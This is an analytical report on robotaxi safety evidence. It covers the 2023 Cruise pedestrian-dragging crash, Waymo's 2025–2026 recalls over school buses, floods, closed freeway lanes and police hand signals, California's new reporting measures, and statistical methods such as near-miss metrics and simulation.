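On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing near Market and Fifth Streets against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching almost 8 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. The driver of the Nissan fled.

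Exponent, an engineering firm working for Cruise's lawyers at Quinn Emanuel, reconstructed the crash in a report published in January 2024. It found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact it classified as minor. The woman's legs were still in view of one of the car's cameras, but the software did not identify or track her as a person under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

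California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless operation everywhere two days later. In November, it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

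Cruise's first report of the crash to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. The company later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Anyone who relied on the first report would have learned of a pedestrian collision started by another driver, but not of the dragging, which involved a defect in Cruise's software.

### What a single crash can refute

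The crash was very weak evidence of Cruise's average rate of serious crashes. At Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about one such crash over 5 million miles. Even a fleet five times safer would have a 19% chance of at least one over that distance. Teoh's team found two serious-injury crashes among Cruise's 41, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from about a quarter of the human benchmark to seven times the benchmark. The argument that Cruise crashed too often depends on its dozens of less severe crashes.

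Uber's crash is somewhat stronger evidence about its average fatality rate, because the company had driven so little. Miller's email implies that the fleet drove about 7,500 miles a day. Even at that pace since September 2016, it would have covered only about 4 million miles by the time of the crash, and human drivers would have had about a 4% chance of a death over that distance. But Uber's record attracts attention because its car killed someone, and several companies were testing at the time, so the chance that at least one of them would have an early death was higher than 4%.

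A single crash can refute a claim about how a car behaves in a particular situation, such as the assumption in a company's safety case that its car will recognise a person crossing mid-block or stay still when someone is trapped underneath. The software would probably make the same mistake whenever the same conditions arose. Uber and Cruise each treated the fault as real and changed the design. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

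Neither example proves that another company's cars have the same fault. Teoh and colleagues caution that such high-profile events may not be representative of Level 4 vehicles' wider crash record. It would be a mistake to judge Waymo or Cruise by how well or badly the other's cars drove.

Cruise's record before October 2023 could easily have shown no sign of the dragging fault. Only two of its 41 police-reportable crashes involved hitting a pedestrian, and one of those was presumably the October crash, so the software's response after hitting someone had hardly been tested on the road. Cruise estimated in its recall that, without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet would have between a 61% and a 95% chance of driving 5 million miles without one.

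If a fleet with the same fault drove 4 million miles a week, the rate that Waymo has since reported, it would have such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks on average.

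## Floods, closed freeways, school buses and power cuts

Waymo's fleet now drives enough miles to encounter rare situations every few weeks, and in 2025 and 2026 several of these exposed faults that every car shared. Its cars drove past school buses loading children, stopped in the road during a power cut, entered deep water and drove into closed freeway lanes. Few of these failures involved a collision, and Waymo's rate of injury crashes to June 2026 was still 82% below the human benchmark.

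A company that finds a safety defect in its cars has to recall them and file a report with NHTSA. For a robotaxi this seldom involves a garage. Waymo owns its cars, and it usually sends them new software or restricts where they drive, often before it files the report. It issued five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026:

| Recall | Cars | Fault | Remedy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
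| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on before a school bus had finished loading | New software | More violations |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | Interim limits on where and when the cars drive | Service suspended in Atlanta because of floods |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software and better tracking of planned closures | 11 more incidents in closed lanes |
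| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving for now | No final fix yet |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | New software | Too early to tell |

Waymo's earlier recalls were for more familiar mistakes. The cars might misjudge the movement of a towed vehicle or respond badly to a pole, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). In May 2025 the company also recalled 1,212 cars because they could hit gates and chains.

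### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and passed the stop arm on the other side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation after seeing a media report.

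Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its software to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and this feature had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. While waiting for a school bus, a car with the new release sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on to clear the way.

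When NHTSA opened the investigation, it thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, because Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about 2 million a week. If Waymo's account is right, most of those miles came before the fault existed and could not have revealed it. The release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, and the first incident that Waymo attributes to it happened on 22 September.

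Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Its cars drove 2 million miles a week, or about 18 million between mid-September and the end of the repair, so they received one citation every 1.5 million miles. A Waymo is in a crash with a reported injury about as often. There were more violations than citations, because some violations weren't cited. In a letter sent soon after 18 November, Austin ISD (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a student was crossing the street during one of them. It also reports six violations in Atlanta.

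Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, ahead of its normal release schedule. The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured it on 5 November that the new software was in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* also lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, after every affected car had been updated.

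By mid-January the Austin total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The five violations in about eight weeks were well below the old rate of 1.5 a week. But if holidays closed the schools for three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced only seven or eight, which is too close to five to show that the repair had worked.

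At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of an undivided road, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Waymo's November update had changed how the software behaved when it calculated that the car was in the way, but it did not protect against a wrong answer from a remote agent.

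Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Human drivers break this law too, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often before deciding on the recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its software fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

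An Austin school police official compared Waymo unfavourably with human drivers, telling FOX 7 that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because one motorist meets few stopped buses in a semester, while Waymo's cars meet them all over the city every school day. A fair comparison would divide violations by the number of stopped buses encountered. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each car.

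In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 cars. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, but their number is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

Even if most of the incidents came after the update, it may still have helped, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in the nine weeks before the repair was complete and 60 in the 35 or so school weeks since. The weekly number would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.7, or by 61%, while the fleet was growing. That would be a real improvement, but it would fall short of the repair that Waymo had described. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre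 une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but the months since March include the summer holidays, and a violation without a witness or a camera brings no citation.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, some for a long time, and the company suspended its service.

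Waymo explained a few days later that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes contacted remote staff for confirmation before crossing. With so many lights out at once, the requests came faster than the staff could answer them.

A simple model shows how cars that are each cautious can together block a city. Suppose 500 cars are out, and every two minutes each moving car reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out, requesting help at one in ten of these junctions. At first the fleet sends 25 requests a minute. If staff can answer only ten a minute, a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 200 cars are still moving and together send ten requests a minute. The other 300 are stopped in the road, and each waits half an hour on average.

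On an ordinary day the same staff would have plenty of spare time. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's California fleet stopped for remote assistance about 1.2 times a minute in total. Years of quick answers at that rate would not have predicted a half-hour wait, because a queue forms only when requests exceed what the staff can handle.

Waymo's remedy was to send the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. In the model, if the cars requested help at one junction in 50 instead of one in ten, the whole fleet would send five requests a minute and no lasting queue would form. The effect on the street depends on how many requests the cars still make, and only another large power cut would test that properly.

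The stoppage would have had little effect on a crash rate even if it had lasted all week. A stationary car adds no miles, and it may get in the way of an ambulance without hitting anything. California's new reports on immobilised vehicles should cover such events.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed down but drove in, and the flood swept it away without injuring anyone, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

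So the car had detected the danger but responded to it wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads the cars "may slow but not stop" for such water. The report leaves the field for the cause blank. The software may have been designed to avoid stopping on fast roads, which is risky because the driver behind may not expect it. All 3,791 driverless cars had the fault, including those with Waymo's newer, sixth-generation system.

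That same day, Waymo barred the fleet from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. When it filed its report in May, it was still developing a final remedy.

The limits depend on knowing where water will collect, and a blocked drain can flood one street while the next stays dry. On 22 May, a month after the limits took effect, Claims Journal reported in a headline that Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta because its cars had trouble with floods. Suspending service is a safe response to a flood, but Waymo would have had less need to do it if the limits had kept its cars out of floodwater.

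Limits of this sort also make the later record harder to interpret. If the company keeps its cars off the road whenever a road might flood, they will have no accidents in floods, but that record won't show whether the software would now stop. The company has reduced its exposure to the hazard, but *r*, the failure rate when cars encounter it, is still unknown.

Snow and ice raise the same difficulty, and there is even less evidence about them. None of the five recalls concerned them, and Waymo's service in Denver, where the cars will meet snow, opened only in September 2026. If Waymo suspends service there whenever it snows, the first winter's figures will cover only days without snow.

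### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying public passengers on freeways in November 2025. This added the hazard of freeway construction zones, for which city driving is only partial preparation. Construction on a city street usually forces traffic to slow down, but on a freeway a line of cones may be all that separates a crew from cars at full speed.

The first known incidents came five months later in Phoenix, where one Waymo drove past signs for a closed ramp into planned roadworks on 11 April 2026 and five did so on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. A passenger in one told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking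 out as we got closer to the merge."

Waymo said its software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard. The company restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

Twelve of these 13 entries fell on two days. If the entries had fallen at random over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance of at least one day having seven or more would have been about one in two million. A closure on a busy route can affect one car after another, because they all run the same software and meet the same cones. When that happens, 13 entries are much weaker evidence about the number of dangerous closures than they seem, and a few quiet weeks are weak evidence that the problem has gone.

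The June remedy included new software that improved the cars' recognition of freeway construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be in one. The software also improved their response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo also changed its operations so that staff could better identify planned closures and give more help to a car that had entered one. It began updating cars on 16 June, started to restore freeway service on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

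The remedy did not prevent further incidents. Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring, but the incidents come in clusters, so a difference of two is too small to prove anything. The rate per mile could have fallen substantially, because the fleet had grown and its freeway mileage may have grown faster, but Waymo does not publish the freeway mileage needed to calculate it.

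California's DMV pointed to two events. In one, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates this to 5 November, which would put it among the first eight. In the other, which Potter dates to the next day, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which police cars hold back all the vehicles behind them. A Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

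A traffic break needs no cones or signs, so a car could be much better at recognising roadworks and still fail to recognise a traffic break. The June software had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles where the cars detected a possible construction zone. Nothing in Waymo's description suggests that this part of the remedy would have helped on an open stretch of Interstate 280.

On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from every freeway in the state. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that, according to the DMV, the cars had kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures and restrictions. Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It continued testing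 on freeways with specialists at the wheel and offering rides on ordinary streets.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody had been hurt or hit. The first claim fits the record less well than the second, because Waymo's cars had at least 24 known incidents in closed lanes or freeway works that year, and the incidents continued after a recall intended to end them. The company filed a new recall on 19 November covering 4,488 cars, apparently its entire driverless fleet. It was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

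None of the 11 autumn incidents involved a collision, but 11 is too few to show that collisions are rare in such incidents. Even if the incidents were independent, the record would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a collision in as many as 24% of such incidents. Several happened together, so the true upper limit is higher. Construction workers could reasonably object to a risk of that size, whatever Waymo's record elsewhere.

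### A police officer out of sight

Waymo filed its second recall of 19 November because of a collision. One of its cars had been following a police officer's directions at a junction when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car apparently drove on once it could no longer see the officer. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there.

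The fault broadly resembles the one in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg. Each time that car's software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier movements. In both cases the software needed to retain information it had already recorded, but Waymo has not published enough detail about its fault to show whether the cause was similar.

Waymo completed the update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Police in Austin had reported trouble with Waymo's cars and hand signals since at least January, according to FOX 7. It is unclear whether those cases had the same cause. If they did, the fault persisted for most of a year before a collision led to a recall.

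### Rare combinations and a growing fleet

In most of these failures, the cars had already detected what they needed to respond to. The car in San Antonio had measured the water, and the cars in Austin had stopped for the bus. The cars failed at the next step, when one rule conflicted with another. They had to choose between staying behind the bus and getting out of its way, or between keeping out of the closed lane and avoiding another hazard.

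Such conflicts are much rarer than the situations that produce them. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and, at one in 1,000 of those buses, it also calculates that it is blocking somebody. The two would then occur together once every 10 million miles, so a company could encounter many school buses in testing without ever encountering the conflict.

At Waymo's 4 million miles a week, the combination would come up every two and a half weeks. With the 20,000 cars that Waymo reportedly wants by the end of 2027, and the same mileage per car, it would come up about twice a week. The crash rate per mile would be the same, but local officials would have to deal with the failure far more often. This growth in mileage may partly explain the run of recalls in 2026, because it gives existing weaknesses more chances to appear.

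A single software release introduced the school bus fault, so growth does not explain it. Growth does not explain the freeway failures either, because Waymo had only recently opened freeways to passengers. Its long record on city streets was evidence of general competence, such as keeping a safe distance, but could not include a failure at a closed freeway ramp.

Crash rates were a poor measure of these failures, most of which caused no contact or injury. In Austin, Waymo's cars had about seven injury crashes from the start of driverless service to the end of 2025, while the school district counted 24 bus violations in roughly five months. Anyone who tracked only crashes would have missed the city's largest complaint about the cars. Waymo's published comparison would have excluded the freeway entries even if they had ended in collisions, because it covers only surface streets.

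One event near a school did enter the crash figures. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that estimate is right, a crash rate counts this collision against Waymo even though its car did better than a person would have. The rate leaves out the bus violations, in which the cars plainly broke a rule meant to protect children.

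### Waymo's reply

Waymo answers criticism of these failures by citing its injury record, which is strong evidence about the total harm its cars do. Its cars had three serious crashes, against an expected 58. The failures described here would have had to cause about 55 more to cancel that advantage, and none is known to have caused a serious injury. Banning the cars from all of a city's streets because of the school bus violations would probably have led to more injuries.

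But that record comes from other roads, so it doesn't show whether the cars should drive on freeways. The DMV did not restrict the part of the service that is better supported by evidence. Its order fits the evidence well and is narrower than the 2023 suspension of Cruise, which took away all of the company's driverless permits.

Waymo can also correct its cars through software updates faster than any government could retrain thousands of human drivers. It changed the limits on 3,791 cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, and it corrected the school bus software in 3,067 cars within two weeks of starting. But updates can also spread new faults across the fleet, whereas human drivers do not all develop the same bad habit at once. The August 2025 release put the school bus fault in every Waymo car in a few weeks.

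How much the speed is worth depends on whether the fixes work, and road mileage is a slow way of finding out. By the 3/*r* rule, a fleet that used to fail at a rate *r* must drive

*n* ≈ 3/(*r*/10) = 30/*r*

miles without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a fix has cut the rate by at least 90%. In other words, it has to drive 30 times the old average distance between failures. The result varies enormously with the kind of failure:

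| Failure | Old average distance between failures | Clean miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus citations | 1.5 million miles | 45 million | 11 weeks |
| Driving into a flood, if San Antonio was the only case | About 230 million miles | 6.9 billion | 33 years |

The school bus fix could therefore have been tested fairly on the road within one school term, and the violations in December and January were early evidence that it was incomplete. Accumulating miles is not a practical way to test a fix for floods. Waymo would instead have to count encounters with flooded roads, drive cars towards water on a test track, or simulate many depths and speeds. These tests can give an answer within weeks, but outsiders would have to trust that the company had chosen realistic cases.

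Waymo's freeway remedy failed even though the company had studied 13 entries, updated its software and procedures, and kept the cars off freeways for more than a month. This failure is stronger evidence against relying on quick fixes than the failure of a careless patch would have been. Waymo presumably tested the software before resuming service, but the tests did not predict the failures that autumn. Either they missed the kinds of closure that the cars later encountered, or Waymo accepted some remaining risk.

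Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. It has not said how many closures a car must handle correctly to count as reliable, and it has given no date for a decision. If it wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, Waymo would have to show that its cars had passed about 3,000 different closures in a row without entering one. The closures would have to be different because seven cars passing the same cones on the same night would provide little more evidence than one car.

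## Warning signs other than crashes

Many of Waymo's failures in 2025 and 2026 caused no collision, so crash counts gave little warning of them. An event that happens more often than crashes could give earlier warning, as long as it becomes more common when serious crashes become more likely. Showing that link is much harder than finding frequent events, and nobody managed to show it for disengagements.

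### What California counts now

California now counts system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking instead of disengagements. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automation from reliably doing its share of the driving "on a sustained basis". Each time a safety driver takes over because of a system failure, the company must report the time, the coordinates and a cause from a standard list. It can no longer leave out a takeover on the grounds that a simulation predicted a harmless outcome.

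An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The company reports how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks, or was one of several stuck within 50 metres of one another.

Hard braking means that the automation cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. That deceleration is a little over half of what a car can manage on a dry road. The definition applies only where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher.

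The reports a company owes depend on its permit. The last column follows California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which covers commercial deployment:

| Measure | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Paid robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | None | None |
| Immobilisations | None | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Miles | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

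Only one of the three new measures therefore covers Waymo's paid service. Like the old disengagement reports, the other two will omit most of a successful company's driving.

### A takeover that no longer counts

Suppose a test car pulls out around a double-parked van into the path of a bus, and the safety driver takes the wheel in time. Under the old rule in the California Code of Regulations, this was a disengagement if safety required the driver to take over.

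If the software misjudges a gap and the driver brakes, the company may have nothing to report under the new rules. No part of the car has broken, and the software could have driven normally for the rest of the day, so the company can reasonably argue that no malfunction stopped the software from driving reliably on a sustained basis. The event is not reportable as hard braking, because the driver braked rather than the automation, or as an immobilisation, because the car had a driver.

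Another company might report the same event as a system failure, since the definition includes driving that is "degraded or inhibited". Companies now have to judge whether a bad decision counts as a malfunction, instead of whether safety required a takeover.

| Event during testing | Old rule | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Driver takes over as the car pulls out in front of a bus | Disengagement | Probably nothing |
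| A sensor fails and the driver takes over | Disengagement | System failure |
| The car brakes hard for a plastic bag on a 40 mph road, then drives on | Nothing | Hard braking |
| A driverless car stops in a lane and staff fetch it | Disengagement if safety required it | Immobilisation |
| The car never notices a cyclist and narrowly misses her | Nothing | Nothing |

The California DMV defended the change by saying that the new data would reflect actual performance problems instead of cautious habits. The data will do that for broken sensors and crashed computers. But most of the failures behind Waymo's recalls were bad driving decisions, like the one beside the van, made while the equipment was working.

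### What the new reports could foretell

As of early December 2026, the DMV does not appear to have published any figures from the new reports, so nobody outside the agency can yet check whether those figures predict safety.

The published figures may still be incomplete. Companies must submit a redacted version of their data and explain the redactions, and the DMV may release that version to the public. This problem has already affected the utilities commission's data on stopped vehicles. SFCTA found that the commission's website listed confidentiality claims going back more than three years as still under review.

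There is little evidence that immobilisations predict crashes. Cruise's cars stalled in groups two months before the crash of October 2023, but the software fault that led the car to drag a pedestrian had no known connection with the stalling. Waymo's cars also blocked streets and fire crews that year, and Waymo later had a good injury record. Some stops result from outside interference rather than software. The California State Assembly noted in its briefing on the new rules that activists immobilised robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

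Immobilisations are still worth counting because they can do harm themselves, such as delaying an ambulance. But the definition excludes a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove on with advice from remote staff, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it. The Assembly's paper nonetheless gives the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 as an example of immobilisation, while mentioning that Waymo's cars ultimately completed their trips. The list of ways to clear the lane also includes a command from a remote assistant, so companies may interpret the rule differently.

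Hard braking is more directly linked to crashes, because a car that brakes unnecessarily is more likely to be hit from behind. The Assembly's paper cites a study in which 58% of automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. NHTSA investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking after several such crashes, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars did make mistakes in serious crashes, they were almost always too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

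Even so, the braking reports leave out paid service and slower streets. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 mph or less. The count also rises whether a car brakes hard for a plastic bag or for a child, so a low rate is not necessarily good. Uber would probably have had no hard braking to report from the night its car killed Elaine Herzberg, because it had programmed the car to delay braking and then slow gently. Companies could lower their hard-braking rates by programming their cars the same way.

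In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars had entered closed lanes without hitting anyone, Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV's rules allow an immediate restriction if there is a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish. This warning sign might not have appeared in any of these reports, because a car can drive into roadworks without stalling, braking hard or having a driver take over.

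Police officers may fill part of this gap. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. An officer can report a car for passing a school bus this way, but only if the officer sees it happen.

SFCTA proposed using measures like these without proving that they predict crashes. Under its 2025 plan, a company would pass through five stages, starting with a safety driver and ending with unrestricted driverless service. It would have to keep its rates of collisions, unplanned stops, disengagements, retrievals and obstructions of emergency crews below set limits or risk dropping back a stage. SFCTA calls this risk management rather than proof of safety. The distinction is sensible, because a city can reasonably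 slow a fleet that keeps stalling even if nobody knows how many injuries that will prevent. However, the limits were placeholders, and SFCTA tested the plan on invented data because the real data were inadequate.

### Measuring near misses

California's braking reports have one feature that could make them more useful than a simple count. They give the distance to the object that made the car brake and the speed at which the car was approaching it. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time to collision, the most common measure of a near miss:

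*TTC* = *D* / (*v*₁ − *v*₂)

Here *D* is the gap between two vehicles, *v*₁ is the speed of the rear vehicle and *v*₂ is the speed of the front one. If a car doing 15 metres per second (34 mph) is 30 metres behind one doing 5, the gap closes at 10 metres per second and the time to collision is 3 seconds. Researchers often count anything below about 1.5 seconds as a conflict, and at these speeds the car would reach that threshold at a gap of 15 metres.

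The time-to-collision formula assumes that neither vehicle changes speed or direction. It also does not detect tailgating, because two cars travelling nose to tail at the same speed have an infinite time to collision. When paths cross, researchers often instead use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

Most evidence that near misses track crashes comes from human driving. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) used cameras and sensors in 100 cars around Washington, D.C., and recorded 82 crashes and 761 near-crashes over about 2 million miles. A near-crash was an event in which someone had to manoeuvre rapidly to avoid a crash. At those rates, estimating the near-crash rate to within 20% would take about 250,000 miles, compared with 2.3 million for the crash rate.

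Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) analysed the same data in *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies*. They found a strong relationship between the frequencies of crashes and near-crashes, and no evidence that the two had different causes. However, using near-crashes in place of crashes tended to understate how much a given factor raised the risk of a crash. Most of the crashes were minor, so the study provides little evidence about deaths.

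In *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation*, a study for the Federal Highway Administration, Gettman, Pu and colleagues (2008) simulated traffic at 83 junctions with traffic lights in British Columbia. They used time to collision to count conflicts, or near misses, and compared the counts with the crashes recorded at each junction. Conflicts explained only 41% of the variation in crashes, while a conventional model based on traffic volume explained 68%. There were also roughly 20,000 simulated conflicts for every real crash, so a small error in that ratio would greatly change a forecast.

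No published study appears to have compared robotaxi companies' near-miss rates with their later crash rates. The results for people may not carry over, because the same near miss can be more or less dangerous depending on who is driving. Take the car above at 15 metres, with 1.5 seconds to collision. The braking it needs to avoid the car in front is

*a* = (*v*₁ − *v*₂)² / 2*D*

where *D* is now the gap left when the brakes take hold. The delay before braking makes an enormous difference:

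| Delay before braking | Gap left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 13 metres | 3.8 metres per second squared |
| 1 second | 5 metres | 10 metres per second squared |

Software that reacted in 0.2 seconds could avoid the collision without reaching California's threshold for hard braking. A person who took a full second to react would have to brake about as hard as any ordinary car can. A robotaxi that often came within 1.5 seconds of a collision might therefore be safer than its near-miss rate suggests, provided it had seen the other car. Even a few near misses with cars it had not seen should worry its engineers.

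Companies could now test whether near misses predict crashes. Waymo records the positions of the road users around its cars, even when the cars do not brake. It could publish near misses by city for one year and crashes by city for the next, though five cities would be too few for a conclusive test.

### Testing dangerous situations in simulation

Simulation lets engineers create a dangerous situation instead of waiting for one to occur on the road. They take situations from crash records and test drives, or invent them, then vary the speeds, distances and reactions of other road users. They run the driving software through each version, count the collisions, and weight them by how often each situation occurs in real driving.

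This is the equation from the start of the report with simulation supplying the failure rates. A small made-up example shows the calculation:

| Situation | Times per million miles | Share ending in a collision | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car pulls out of a side street | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car | 20 | 1 in 200 | 0.1 |
| An oncoming driver crosses the centre line | 1 | 1 in 5 | 0.2 |
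| Total | | | 0.5 |

To measure the failure rate in the first row to within 20%, a company needs about 96 collisions, which would take 96,000 simulated runs or 480 million miles of road driving. It can also repeat the simulated runs for every new software release, which it cannot do with the road driving.

The company still has to measure the frequencies on the road, and the rarest are the hardest to estimate. If it has driven 5 million miles and met five oncoming drivers on the wrong side of the road, the true frequency could be from 0.3 to 2.3 per million miles. The total collision rate would then lie between about 0.4 and 0.8 even if the simulator were perfect, and more simulator runs would not narrow that range.

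Leaving a situation out of the simulation can cause a larger error. Suppose the software also crashes half the time in a situation that nobody thought to include and that occurs once every million miles. The true rate is then 1.0 crashes per million miles, twice the estimate, and the simulation results would not reveal the error.

In Waymo's best-known study of this kind, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software in place of one of the human drivers. For some crashes they could do this twice, once for the driver who started the crash and once for the driver who had to respond.

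| Waymo's role | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who started the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The 52 successes are less surprising than they look, since many fatal crashes begin with speeding, drunk driving or running a red light, which Waymo designs its cars not to do. The 39 cases in the second row are a harder test of the software. It avoided 82% of those crashes, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about two-thirds to nine-tenths. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit Waymo's simulated car from behind.

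Using every suitable fatal crash from one place avoids some of the problems with weighting, because common kinds of crash appear more often in the sample. But the sample contains only situations in which people crashed, so an autonomous car could avoid all 72 crashes and still kill people in ways that human drivers do not. Human drivers rarely drag an injured pedestrian while trying to pull over, or pass a school bus because they think they are blocking it.

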